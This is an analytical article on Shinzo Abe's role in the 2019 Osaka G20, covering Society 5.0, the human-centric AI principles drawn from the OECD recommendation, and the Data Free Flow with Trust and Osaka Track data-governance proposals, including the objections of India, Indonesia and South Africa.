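# Shinzo Abe on human-centric AI and data governance at the 2019 G20

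## Abe, Society 5.0 and the G20 presidency

Shinzo Abe (1954–2022) was prime minister of Japan from 2006 to 2007 and again from 2012 to 2020. On 28 and 29 June 2019 he chaired the Osaka summit of the G20, a forum of large economies. The leaders welcomed the group's first principles on artificial intelligence, and most of them backed Abe's plan for international rules on data. He called the plan "Data Free Flow with Trust" (DFFT), meaning that data should cross borders freely while rules protect privacy, intellectual property and security. Both proposals drew on Society 5.0, a domestic programme through which Abe's government hoped to use machines to make an ageing country richer.

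Abe belonged to the conservative Liberal Democratic Party and was the grandson of an earlier prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi. His first government lasted a year. His second lasted almost eight and focused mainly on the economy. "Abenomics" combined loose monetary policy, government spending and structural reform, the "three arrows" meant to counter two decades of falling prices and weak growth. Abe (2019), in *Policy Speech by Prime Minister Shinzo Abe to the 198th Session*, told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that the economy had grown by more than 10% in six years. He also called the low birth rate and the ageing population the greatest challenge to further growth. Over the thirty years of the Heisei era, then about to end, the share of old people had risen from about 10% to about 30%.

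Abe defended free trade abroad while the United States was turning away from it. After President Trump left the Trans-Pacific Partnership in January 2017, Abe's government helped keep the other eleven countries together, and a revised agreement came into force at the end of 2018. A trade agreement with the European Union followed in February 2019. This record was useful for a leader about to propose world rules on data. Abe announced his resignation in August 2020, citing a chronic bowel disease, and left office the next month. On 8 July 2022 a gunman shot him dead at an election rally in Nara.

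### Society 5.0

Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's vision of a society that uses AI, connected devices and robots to grow its economy and solve social problems such as ageing. It is supposed to do both together by closely merging "cyberspace" and physical space. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Society 5.0*, the term first appeared in the Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, which Abe's cabinet adopted on 22 January 2016. The number marks it as the fifth stage of society, after the hunting, agricultural, industrial and information stages.

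The Cabinet Office's later account of how Society 5.0 would work relies on digital twins, which are software copies of things in the real world. Every element of society would have one, so planners could redesign a business or a city in software before making the changes in the real world. This is very ambitious if taken literally, but the examples Abe gave the Diet in January 2019 were more everyday: self-driving vehicles for old people, earlier detection of illness from temperature and blood pressure data, and online medical care for the bedridden.

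The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, the government's non-binding statement of March 2019, most plainly lists the problems Society 5.0 was meant to solve: a falling birth rate, an ageing population, a labour shortage, rural depopulation and rising public spending. According to the statement, Japan was facing these problems before other mature societies and could show them how to solve them.

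Society 5.0 soon spread from science policy to economic policy. It entered the cabinet's main economic policy paper in 2016 and then its growth strategy, according to the technology journal Hitachi Hyoron's introduction to an interview with Yuko Harayama, a member of the government's science council. By 2019 Abe was telling the Diet that reaching Society 5.0 before other countries was itself the growth strategy. This helps explain why a phrase about a "human-centered" society so often appears alongside promises about productivity.

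Later cabinets have kept the term Society 5.0 but changed its meaning, and it no longer organises science and technology policy. The sixth plan, of March 2021, redescribed it as a sustainable and resilient society that keeps people safe and lets them pursue well-being in different ways. The seventh plan, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *科学技術・イノベーション基本計画* (2026), covers 2026 to 2030. It keeps the existing Society 5.0 "in mind" but redefines the goal around a strong economy, national security and individual well-being. According to an OECD analyst's summary, *7th Basic Plan for the Promotion of Science and Technology* (2026), the sixth plan emphasised Society 5.0 as a social vision, while the seventh gives more weight to research strength, growth and economic security. *The Cabinet Approved 7th Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan* (2026), an English account from Japan's science and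 technology agency, JST, covers the plan's six pillars and its target of 60 trillion yen in government research spending without mentioning Society 5.0.

Critics object first that this way of thinking puts technology before social reform. In *Robo sapiens japanicus* (2017), the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson made a similar complaint about Innovation 25, a plan from Abe's first term that pictured a Japanese household of 2025 with a robot in it. She argued that the robots served to preserve the conventional family and spare the country harder choices, such as immigration. James Wright, in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), watched a care home try out machines for lifting, conversation and comfort, and found that they tended to make more work for the staff. Society 5.0 similarly counts on technology to address social problems, though neither book covers it as a whole.

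Abe's own figures give the critics some support. He told the Diet that between 2013 and 2018 the working-age population fell by 4.5 million while the number of people in work rose by 2.5 million, and he attributed the increase to women and older workers, not to machines. The figures also count against the stronger complaint that his government offered technology in place of reform. In the same speech, Abe gave care robots only half a sentence, while promising free early education, higher pay for senior care workers, limits on overtime and, from April 2019, the admission of more foreign workers.

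The Social Principles also offered an answer, arguing that Japan would have to redesign its schools, industries, social systems and government along with its technology. But they called the result an "AI-Ready Society" and described it as a society adapted to the use of AI, which is more or less what the critics were worried about. Japan's Cabinet Office has since promised to bring in the humanities and social sciences to deal with the ethical and legal questions that new technology raises.

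The other common objection is that Society 5.0 invites surveillance. A digital twin of every element of society requires data about all of them, and the Cabinet Office of Japan said that in an AI-ready country all information should be in a form that AI can analyse. The same officials acknowledged that AI can infer a person's politics, finances and tastes from records of behaviour with great accuracy, and they rejected a society in which AI is used to control how people behave. They wanted individuals to have a real part in managing their own data, whether governments or companies were using the AI.

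This is a clear enough statement of intent, but it binds nobody, so the protection depends on ordinary privacy law. Abe's promises in that area were in tension. In the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Policy Speech by the Prime Minister to the 201st Session* (2020), he offered people the power to stop the use of their personal data. He also promised to lead the world in big data by anonymising personal information, and to put up roadside cameras against dangerous drivers.

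### What Abe said about AI

Abe often spoke about AI, but seldom at length. His fullest statement as prime minister was *Address by H.E. Mr. Shinzo Abe, Prime Minister of Japan* (Abe, 2017), which he gave on 19 March 2017 when he opened the CeBIT technology fair in Hannover alongside the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. He said that machines with AI no longer performed single narrow functions and needed a new definition. They would solve problems such as health and energy supply, and since no one machine, company or country could do that alone, he said the important thing was to connect them. He asked Germany and Japan to write common technical standards and curricula. He also divided human history into five chapters, from hunting in the forest to Society 5.0, and predicted that the fifth would be bright.

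In Hannover he also declared that Japan "has no fear of AI" and that people there did not worry about machines taking their jobs. This was salesmanship, but it also had an economic basis. A country that is running out of workers has less to lose from automation than one with many unemployed, and Abe wanted Japan to be the first to prove that an economy can grow through innovation while its population shrinks. He did warn about power and money, saying that rules for a connected economy had to be fair and open to democratic judgement so that wealth did not collect in a few hands and those who ignored the law did not gain an advantage.

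Abe spoke more urgently at home. In a speech in late 2017, published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, he named AI, robots and connected devices as the means to a "productivity revolution". In *Policy Speech by Prime Minister Shinzo Abe to the 196th Session* (Abe, 2018), delivered in January 2018, he described ageing and the low birth rate as a national crisis and warned that the economy had no future unless Japan got ahead of that revolution. He offered tax cuts to companies that invested and raised wages, and a "regulatory sandbox" in which firms could try new services without being bound by existing rules.

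Abe's remarks most relevant to the G20 principles came on 28 January 2019, when he told the Diet that AI "must be used solely for humans" and that humans must be held responsible for its results. He said Japan would take the lead in establishing human-centred ethical principles. He gave the subject two sentences, between a passage on the free flow of data and one on school reform. A little earlier, he had said that the state's most important role in a time of rapid technical change was to create conditions in which people could trust new systems and move over to them with peace of mind. On this view, ethical principles are partly a way to get AI adopted, as well as a way to restrain it.

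At other times Abe left out the risks. At the Science and Technology in Society forum in Kyoto in October 2018, the host, Koji Omi, mentioned job losses and threats to privacy. Abe's remarks, as excerpted in VX News' *Japan's Shinzo Abe Opens STS Forum* (2018), were about innovation, a word he said three times, as he had in Hannover. A year later, in the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Address by the Prime Minister at the Science and Technology in Society* (2019), he offered to be the scientists' "cheerleader in chief" and recommended innovation as the answer to movements against growth, capitalism, globalism and plastic, but did not mention AI. In January 2020 he told the Diet that the volume of data an AI analyses now affects competitiveness, and that the new technologies would greatly affect security as well as the economy.

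He returned to that last thought after he left office. *Speech of Prime Minister Abe* (Abe 2022) is the text of a video address he gave on 12 December 2021 to the Boston Global Forum, an American policy group, which posted it two days after his death. It dwells on danger more than his other speeches on the subject do: AI that helps cyberattackers, governments that use deepfakes to spread disinformation and incite their own citizens, and autonomous weapons. He wanted states to monitor how advanced technologies were developing, business and government to write guidelines against misuse, and international talks on autonomous weapons to continue, which might lead to rules. He wanted to work with allies and other democracies, a narrower group than the G20.

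In all these speeches the danger comes from people, whether companies that gather up the wealth, criminals or hostile governments. Abe did not raise the possibility in them that AI might escape human control. His January 2019 line about human responsibility comes closest, but it concerns who answers for the results more than whether anyone can stop the machine. The record is thin, mostly a few prepared sentences in speeches about other subjects, and his answers to questions in the Diet may contain more. But it fits well with the G20 proposals, which also deal with how people use AI and data and whether the public will trust the outcome.

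### What a G20 chair can do

In 2019 the G20 consisted of nineteen countries and the European Union, which together produced more than four-fifths of the world's output. Its leaders have met regularly since the 2008 financial crisis, and The Japan Times (2019) noted that Japan had not chaired the group since the summits became important. Japan had never chaired it before, as Abe (2019) told reporters in Osaka in *Presidency Press Conference by Prime Minister Shinzo Abe*.

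The G20 has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and its chair passes to another member every year, which gives the chair more influence than the title suggests. The host government sets the agenda, runs the ministerial meetings in the months before the summit, invites guests and drafts the texts. A declaration needs the assent of all the members, so the chair has to find wording that nobody will refuse, or let a dissenter put its own view on record, as the United States did on climate change at Osaka. The declaration is a political promise that no court enforces, and a government that ignores it risks some embarrassment.

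Three other bodies matter for what became of Abe's proposals. The G7 is an informal forum like the G20, but smaller. Its members are seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, has a large staff in Paris. It does research and agrees standards, most of which, like its recommendation on AI, are not legally binding. By contrast, the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which had 164 members in 2019, are binding treaties with a procedure for settling disputes, so new rules there are very hard to agree.

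Abe openly used his power to set the agenda. In a January speech to the World Economic Forum in Davos, reprinted in the Government of Japan's *We Are Tomodachi Spring 2019* (2019), he said he wanted Osaka to be remembered as the summit that began worldwide data governance. On 30 May, at the Nikkei newspaper group's conference on Asia's future, Abe (2019), in *A Japan Moving Forward, and the Future Being Built Together with Asia*, said he wanted the leaders to discuss free trade, the digital economy, and innovation for the environment. He compared data to the oil of the previous century and complained that the WTO had failed to keep up with a changing economy.

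A message on Japan's aims for the summit (The World and Japan Database, 2019) contained a promise of a "human-centered future society". But Abe did not mention AI in the Nikkei speech a month before Osaka. He campaigned for the data plan himself and left the AI principles largely to his ministers.

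## How the G20 came to adopt AI principles

The G20 AI Principles are taken almost word for word from a text the OECD adopted in Paris in May 2019. Japanese ministers had been asking for international principles since 2016, and two Japanese professors were in the group that prepared the OECD's draft. One of them was also chairing a council in Tokyo that wrote Japan's own principles, so working out who contributed what takes some care.

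### From Takamatsu to the OECD

In April 2016, Abe's communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, hosted the G7's first ministerial meeting on information technology in 21 years, in the city of Takamatsu. Her ministry, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, handed out a one-page *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, which proposed eight principles for people who develop networked AI: transparency, assistance to users, controllability by humans, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The officials took the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as their model, and according to The Japan Times' *Japan to propose basic rules for AI research at G-7 meeting* (2016), they wanted to involve bodies such as the OECD from the start.

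Accounts differ on what the other ministers agreed to. In slides for a UN forum, Tsuchiya (2018) wrote that Takaichi asked the G7 to lead discussions towards guidelines, as a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework, and that the other countries accepted. Takaichi said that they generally supported further discussion, according to The Japan Times' *Japan pushes basic AI rules at G-7 tech meeting* (2016). The official summary, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016), lists many things that "we agreed", but on AI it records only that Japan "proposed" a study of the effects of networked AI, linked to a discussion of possible principles. Japan therefore seems to have secured a discussion of principles, but no commitment to the eight that Japan presented.

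Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications convened a conference of experts in October 2016 and published draft guidelines for AI developers in July 2017, as announced in its *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The guidelines had nine principles, and the new one covered how connected AI systems work together. According to the policy database entry for OECD's *AI R&D Guidelines*, the ministry's experts meant them as a basis for discussion at the G7 and the OECD. That September, G7 ministers meeting in Italy declared that they shared a "vision of human-centric A.I.", as quoted in Intellectual Property Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (2018). The OECD and the Japanese ministry then held a conference on AI policy in Paris in October.

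In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy decided to form an expert group. The group had more than fifty members and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD's list of participants names Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, as chair. It lists Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo and Susumu Hirano of Chuo University for Japan. An official from Takaichi's old ministry also contributed. Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and DeepMind had people in the group, as did trade unions and privacy campaigners. Russia sent two experts, but the list includes nobody for China or Saudi Arabia.

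### The Social Principles

Sudoh was by then also chairing a council on human-centric AI under Japan's Cabinet Office, which first met on 8 May 2018, according to the office's *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018). His deputy was Hiroaki Kitano, the head of Sony's computer science laboratories, who represented the business federation Keidanren. By February 2019 the council had 25 members. Eleven held posts in companies, including Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and Yahoo Japan, and most of the rest were academics or public researchers, including Hirano. A lawyer, a representative of the country's doctors and the secretary of a study group on technology for old people also had seats, but trade unions and privacy groups, which took part at the OECD, did not.

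*Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision* (Maruyama, 2023) applies quantitative text analysis to the council's published minutes from the eight sessions held in 2018. It traces how the principles developed through the topics members discussed at each session. This kind of analysis can show when a subject entered the discussion, but not why members settled on a particular wording.

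The Social Principles came out in March 2019 as a single statement for the whole government. They begin with three values: respect for human dignity, the ability of people from different backgrounds to pursue their own well-being, and sustainability. Seven principles follow, on human-centric use, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and (as one item) fairness, accountability and transparency. Under security, the council warned that AI may respond badly to rare events or deliberate attacks, and advised that society should not depend on one type of AI or only a few.

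The council applied the principles to "highly complex information systems in general" rather than define AI narrowly. Its members pointed out that researchers disagree about the definition, that AI usually works as one part of a larger system, and that vagueness had even helped the field progress. This broad scope avoids arguments about whether a given product counts as AI, but it would make a poor basis for a law, because a company has to know whether a legal duty applies to it.

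Under the human-centric principle, the use of AI must not infringe the fundamental rights that Japan's constitution and international standards guarantee. AI should expand people's abilities, and people "must judge and decide for themselves how to use it". Those who develop, supply or use AI should bear responsibility for the consequences, "depending on the nature of the problem". The Cabinet Office of Japan also wanted education and other safeguards to keep people from relying too much on AI or using it to manipulate one another's decisions. It wanted systems simple enough that nobody ends up "technology poor". Abe's remarks to the Diet in January 2019, that AI must serve only humans and that humans must answer for its results, nearly summarize this principle. The council had been working for eight months by then, so he was probably repeating its ideas.

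On fair competition, the council addressed states as well as firms. It said that a country holding most of the resources for AI should not be able to use that position to collect data unfairly or infringe the sovereignty of others, and that dominant companies should not be able to use theirs to compete unfairly. The council named no country, though readers in 2019 would probably have thought of the United States and China.

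The council wanted other countries to reach a consensus quickly, in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework". Tsuchiya used nearly the same phrase for Takaichi's 2016 proposal. The council also left AI developers and operators to set their own detailed rules.

Japanese officials later claimed that this text had considerable influence. According to Japan's Cabinet Office's *人間中心の AI 社会原則会議（令和２年度 第１回）議事要旨* (2020), the summary of a council meeting in December 2020, the OECD's principles largely reflected the Social Principles, and the G20's then did too. The dates make this doubtful if it means that the OECD worked from the finished statement, because the OECD's committee approved its draft on 14 and 15 March 2019, the same month in which Japan published its own text. But a Japanese draft existed by late 2018, and Sudoh and Hirano could have taken ideas from it to Paris, or just as easily brought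 ideas back.

### Tsukuba and Osaka

Japan originally planned to offer the G20 its own principles. The Nikkei newspaper, which had seen the draft, reported that Japan would call on the G20 to adopt the seven rules in Osaka; the report is reproduced as Science and Technology Office Tokyo's *Japan to hold companies accountable for AI decisions*. 上河辺 (2023) likewise wrote in *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* that Japan proposed them to the group. But on 22 May 2019 the OECD's member governments adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first AI standard agreed between governments. A text that more than half of the G20 had already accepted was presumably much easier to pass than a new one from the host.

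Two and a half weeks later, on 8 and 9 June, G20 trade and digital ministers met together for the first time, in Tsukuba. Three of Abe's ministers chaired the meeting: Hiroshige Seko for trade and industry, Masatoshi Ishida for communications and Taro Kono for foreign affairs. In their statement, the G20 ministers committed to a "human-centered approach to AI" and annexed the G20 AI Principles, which they described as non-binding (G20, 2019).

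The annex has two parts. The G20 "supports" five principles for everyone involved with AI:

- shared benefit: AI should serve people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality
- human-centered values: AI should be fair and respect people's rights
- transparency: people should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to understand its results
- robustness: systems should stay safe and secure for as long as they are in use
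- accountability: those who build or run AI should answer for whether it works properly

It only "takes note of" five recommendations that governments invest in research, build up the data and infrastructure that AI needs, adapt their regulations, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally. In diplomatic language, taking note of something does not mean agreeing with it, so the governments backed the advice for others more firmly than these recommendations to themselves. One possible reason is that the recommendations include working together "in the OECD", to which several G20 members do not belong.

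| | Social Principles (Japan) | OECD AI Principles, 2019 | G20 AI Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Three values and seven principles | Five principles and five recommendations to governments | The OECD's ten items, with weaker backing for the recommendations |
| Definition of AI | None | A definition of an "AI system" | None |
| Contesting a decision | Opportunities for "open dialogue" | Information that lets people challenge the outcome | As in the OECD text |
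| Concentrated power | Warnings about dominant countries and companies | General encouragement of competition | As in the OECD text |
| Follow-up | Revision as circumstances change | A report to the OECD's council within five years | None in the annex |

The G20 principles did not include the most distinctive Japanese ideas, on education for everyone and on dominant countries. The G20 did adopt the general approach of non-binding principles centered on people, but by 2019 Japan shared that approach with the rest of the G7. Japan's influence is easier to see in the ministers' statement, which endorsed the idea of a human-centered future society and named Society 5.0 as the Japanese version of it.

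In paragraph 12 of their Osaka declaration of 29 June, the leaders of the G20 (2019) wrote that responsible AI could help bring about a sustainable and inclusive society. In one later sentence, they committed themselves to a human-centered approach to AI and welcomed the non-binding principles, aiming to build public trust in the technology and "fully realize" its potential. The rest of the paragraph covers regulatory sandboxes, cybersecurity, intellectual property, small firms and smart cities.

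Sudoh's council, the communications ministry and above all the OECD drafted the principles. Abe did not write the text, and his known public contribution to it before the summit was two sentences in the Diet. The OECD would almost certainly have adopted its own principles whoever chaired the G20. *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024) presents the ministry's history as a series of meetings from Takamatsu through the OECD to Osaka. Iida is a senior official of that ministry, so he had reason to begin the story there, but the record of the meetings supports his account.

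Abe deserves some credit for the last step. His government put AI on the G20's agenda, which took the principles beyond the OECD's circle to China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. He was also prime minister throughout the three years of preparation, and Takaichi, Ishida and the Cabinet Office's council all worked under him. He made a real contribution as head of government, but his officials already had a long-running project ready when Japan's G20 presidency began.

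### What China, Russia and Saudi Arabia accepted

Under the second principle, those who build or run AI "should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". Perhaps surprisingly, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia agreed to this, although any of them could have held up the text.

The wording made the principles fairly easy to accept, because a state could support them without thinking it had promised to change anything. They concern "AI actors", which a government can read as meaning companies. In the OECD's text, the term covers any organisation that deploys or operates AI, which would include a police force with a face-recognition system, but the G20 annex omits the definitions. The safeguards need only be "appropriate to the context", and the whole annex is non-binding.

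Later behaviour is consistent with this. Countries outside the OECD can formally adhere to its recommendation, and eight had done so by December 2023, according to an OECD (2024) report on its implementation. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Singapore were among them, but China, Russia and Saudi Arabia were not. Still, their assent in 2019 had some value. Critics at home and abroad can now quote these governments' own words back to them, as they do with other human rights declarations, although this has seldom changed policy.

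### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's algorithm turns down a woman's loan application. Under the transparency principle, the bank should have made her aware that she was dealing with an AI system. It should also help her understand the outcome and, because the decision went against her, give her plain information about the factors and logic behind it so that she can challenge it. The bank might meet this standard by telling her that she had changed jobs three times in two years and that the model treats this as a sign of default, but telling her only that she had a low score would not be enough.

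She could then reply that two of those changes were promotions within one company. To check this, the bank needs records of the data and steps that produced the score, which the robustness principle covers under "traceability". The accountability principle makes the bank answerable for whether the system works properly, but only according to its role. If a software firm built the model and a credit agency supplied the data, they are answerable too, and the annex does not divide the blame among the three.

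In *Idiosyncrasies of the Japanese AI Principles* (2023), Hatakeyama and Oiso found similar gaps in the communications ministry's 2017 and 2019 guidelines. The ministry did not say who should be responsible at each stage, and it encouraged consumers to inform themselves without giving them a right to object.

No G20 body could hear the woman's complaint, and the OECD does not judge individual cases either. She would have to rely on a court or regulator in her own country, under laws on credit, discrimination or personal data. Her options therefore depended on where she lived, much as they had before Osaka. OECD governments acknowledged in their recommendation that such laws were already relevant to AI. In the European Union, data protection law already gave people in most such cases the right to contest a decision made entirely by machine and have a person review it. In the United States,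 lenders already had to give reasons for refusing credit. Nikkei had reported that Japan's draft would require companies to explain this kind of decision, but the final Social Principles call only for "appropriate explanations" that depend on the case.

### Vague principles and later law

The loan case illustrates the common criticism that principles like these are too vague to bind anyone, even morally. Hatakeyama and Oiso discuss a 2020 report for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, that reviewed 116 sets of AI guidelines. Transparency came up in 101 of them, but the reviewers concluded that much of the agreement on values was only apparent, since few of the guidelines defined terms such as responsibility. In Hatakeyama and Oiso's own comparison, the Japanese ministry treated sustainability as something that AI would help to achieve, while other bodies also worried about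 the energy that AI consumes. Both sides could sign a principle on sustainable development and mean different things by it. A participant in a Keio University roundtable on AI that rates people similarly said that the "human-centric" aim was commendable but that specific discussion in Japan had not caught up.

Defenders reply that broad principles come first and that laws can then build on them. Nikkei reported that the Japanese government intended its seven rules as a basis for legislation. The first result was more guidance. According to Hitachi Hyoron, the economy ministry issued guidelines on AI governance in 2021 to help companies apply the Social Principles. Abroad, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, both binding, adopted the OECD's updated definition of an AI system. The OECD counted national AI strategies in 41 of the 46 countries that adhered to its recommendation,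 compared with only a few strategies anywhere in 2017.

The reply seems right but limited. The strategies are weak evidence because governments might well have written them anyway, and the OECD was assessing its own work, largely from what those governments reported. The shared definition is better evidence because lawmakers adopted actual wording from it. The G20 left that definition out of its annex, so the credit for it belongs to the OECD.

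The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers systems that generate content. In May 2024 it revised the principles themselves, adding references to misinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability, and moving traceability and risk management under accountability. The title of the second principle now refers to human rights and democratic values instead of the 2019 version's "human-centred values". By then the European Union had joined, bringing the number of adherents to 47 (OECD, 2024).

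Under the OECD's revision, the bank that refused the woman's loan should also give her plain information about the sources of its data, but only "where feasible and useful", a qualification that the 2019 text did not have. The revision did not alter the G20's annex, which is a separate document.

Under the 2024 text, people should also be able to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that threaten undue harm or behave in undesired ways. Takaichi's ministry had put human control of AI on its list in 2016. The G20 annex addresses this less directly, by mentioning "capacity for human determination" among the safeguards for human rights.

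## Data Free Flow with Trust and the Osaka Track

Abe's campaign for the data plan began five months before the summit. In his Davos speech on 23 January 2019, published as *'Defeatism about Japan is now defeated'*, he argued that data was replacing gasoline as the fuel of economic growth. He said that when John D. Rockefeller was building Standard Oil, nobody knew what to do with gasoline, and it went into the Cuyahoga River, where it caused fires. People took decades to learn its value, and Abe said they had been similarly slow with data. The internet spread from about 1995, but people didn't find that data was driving the economy until almost twenty years into the new century. He added that governments discussing WTO reform were still thinking about goods.

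He then proposed that governments carefully protect personal data, intellectual property and national security intelligence, but let medical, industrial, traffic and other useful data "see no borders", provided that it was anonymous. He called this regime Data Free Flow with Trust and specified that it was for "non-personal data, needless to say". He wanted negotiations to take place on a new "Osaka Track" under the WTO and hoped that the United States, Europe, China, India and African countries would all take part. He expected individuals to gain more than heavy industry, with medicine and schooling reaching villages in sub-Saharan Africa.

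The division was politically shrewd because it set aside personal data, which governments disagree about most. But Abe's two lists overlap. A factory's machine readings are industrial data and may also be a trade secret, and a record of one car's journeys can show where the driver lives even without a name attached. The comparison with gasoline is also awkward for a free trader, since countries with oil expect to be paid for it.

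The limit to non-personal data was gone by June, when the G20 endorsed "data free flow with trust" at Tsukuba and again at Osaka without restricting it to any kind of data. Both texts list privacy and data protection among the challenges that data flows raise, which would make little sense if only anonymous data were moving. One likely reason for the change is that much of the data companies want to send abroad, such as orders, payments and staff records, identifies people, so a rule covering only anonymous data would have helped them little.

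The G20 also wrote that countries should respect legal frameworks "both domestic and international". A government with a data localisation law, which requires data to be stored or processed in the country it comes from, could read this as approval of its law. That probably helps explain why all the members, including China and India, could accept the phrase.

### The arrangement with the European Union

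Japan already had a working example of free flow with trust, and it covered the personal data that Abe had left out. On the day of his Davos speech, the European Commission adopted an adequacy decision, finding that Japan protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there without further safeguards, such as special contracts. Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, recognised the EU's protection in return. This was the EU's first mutual arrangement of this kind.

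Japan had to accept extra rules for data arriving from Europe, which its regulator and courts can enforce:

- Companies must treat information about a person's sex life, sexual orientation or trade union membership as sensitive.
- People keep their rights over data that a company plans to delete within six months, which Japanese law then exempted.
- A company may use the data only for the purposes for which it received them.
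- It may pass them to a third country only with the person's informed consent or under equivalent protection.
- It may treat the data as anonymous only if it destroys the means of identifying people again.

The Japanese government also gave written assurances about when its police and security agencies could look at the data, and set up a way for Europeans to complain. The decision covered transfers to businesses but left out public bodies and most academic research.

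"Trust" here therefore meant meeting a fairly demanding legal test, followed by reviews. The European Commission finished its first review in April 2023 and found that the two systems had converged, partly because Japan had since rewritten its privacy law and dropped the six-month exemption for everyone. The two sides then considered extending the arrangement to universities and public bodies. A separate protocol to their trade agreement, in force since July 2024, restricts data localisation between them.

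This model's weakness is that it grows slowly. The talks between the EU and Japan took about two years, even though the two already had similar laws, and by early 2019 the EU had recognised only about a dozen other countries and territories. A worldwide system would be hard to build this way, especially one that included China.

### Hospital scans and customer records

Suppose a hospital in Lyon wants to send ten thousand lung scans to a company in Nagoya that trains diagnostic software, and a shop, also in Lyon, wants to send its customer records to its Japanese parent company.

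If the hospital has removed every identifying detail and nobody can link a scan back to a patient, the scans are anonymous. European privacy law does not apply to them, so the hospital needs no adequacy decision. At Davos, Abe said he wanted this kind of data to move freely across borders. A government could still keep the scans from leaving under other rules, for example by requiring all health data to stay on local servers, and his proposed WTO rules would have dealt with such barriers.

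The shop's records contain names, addresses and purchases, so the adequacy arrangement covers them and the Davos proposal does not. The parent company can receive them without a special contract, but it cannot use them for an unrelated purpose or freely pass them to an advertising firm in a third country.

The hospital's case becomes harder if it keeps a list linking each scan to a patient so that doctors can follow up on anything the software finds. European law will then usually still treat the scans as personal data, at least in the hospital's hands, and the EU's scheme will apply to them instead of Abe's. Medical researchers often want to keep such a link, so less medical data qualifies as anonymous than one might expect.

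### Ten minutes in Osaka

Abe launched the Osaka Track on 28 June at a side event at the summit. The event lasted about ten minutes and 27 leaders attended, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Leaders' Special Event*. Xi Jinping, Donald Trump, Jean-Claude Juncker of the European Commission and Roberto Azevêdo, the head of the WTO, all spoke in favour. Their support was something of an achievement for Abe, because the United States and China were then fighting a tariff war.

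The *Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy* has 24 signatories, of which 17 were G20 members and seven were guests (Chile, the Netherlands, Senegal, Singapore, Spain, Thailand and Viet Nam). Because India, Indonesia and South Africa did not sign, it was not a declaration by the G20 itself.

In the short Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy, the leaders committed to international policy discussions, including WTO rule-making on "trade-related aspects of electronic commerce". They hoped for a high-standard agreement with as many WTO members as possible, and for substantial progress by June 2020. Abe told the leaders that rules on data flow were urgent, and his foreign ministry described the Osaka Track as rule-making "especially on data flow and electronic commerce". However, the declaration does not promise to let data cross borders, and it does not contain the words "trust" or "privacy".

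The WTO talks also predated the Osaka Track. A group of 71 members launched the initiative in Buenos Aires in December 2017, and 76 agreed in Davos in January 2019 to begin formal negotiations, according to a timeline in *Digital trade and the WTO* (2025) by IISD, a Canadian-based research institute. By the Osaka summit, 78 members were taking part, and Japan was already coordinating the talks with Australia and Singapore. Abe gave the talks a name and the public support of Trump and Xi.

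### The countries that refused

India, Indonesia and South Africa had accepted the phrase "data free flow with trust" in the leaders' declaration, but they objected to the separate track for overlapping reasons.

India and South Africa objected partly on procedural grounds. The WTO makes rules by consensus, and all its members had shared a work programme on electronic commerce since 1998. The two countries wanted to keep discussions in that programme, where a poor country can refuse a rule it dislikes. They feared that a large group would write the rules first and then press everyone else to join.

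They also wanted room to build their own digital industries. American and Chinese companies already dominated online trade, and rules guaranteeing the free movement of data might have made that lead permanent. India's draft e-commerce policy, published in February 2019, was titled "India's Data for India's Development". At Osaka, India's foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, called data a new form of wealth. Abe had similarly compared data to gasoline, but Gokhale drew the opposite conclusion.

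Finally, they wanted control over their citizens' data. In 2018, India's central bank had ordered payment companies to store their data in India so that it could supervise them. Indonesia required many online services to keep data centres in the country. In 2020, India told G20 trade ministers that it could not accept the concept of DFFT because many developing countries had not yet settled their own data laws.

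These arguments vary in strength. The procedural complaint has a basis in WTO law, as later events showed. The industrial argument is plausible for a market as large as India's, but in a small country a localisation law may mainly raise costs for local firms that rely on foreign cloud services. Local storage helps regulators and police access data, but it does not make the data private or secure, and it may expose people's data to their own government.

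The C20, which represents civil society groups at the G20, was also critical and gave its lowest mark to the summit's work on the digital economy.

Supporters of the track replied that countries that stay out lose their say over the rules and may have to accept them later anyway. This is often true of trade agreements, but here the countries outside could still keep the result out of the WTO's rulebook, and the rules they most disliked were dropped without their involvement.

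### From Osaka to Yaoundé

The pandemic delayed the WTO conference planned for June 2020 by two years, and the talks missed their target. The more serious setback came in October 2023, when the Biden administration withdrew its support for the strong rules that the United States had proposed in 2019 for the free flow of data and against data localisation. It said Congress needed room to decide how to regulate large technology companies. China had always been wary of such rules, and without American pressure the other countries that wanted them had little chance of getting them. Negotiators left the rules for later.

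The three coordinators published a final text in July 2024, when 91 members were taking part. The United States did not support the text and considered the national security exception too weak. Brazil, Turkey and Indonesia, which had joined the talks after Osaka, also withheld their support.

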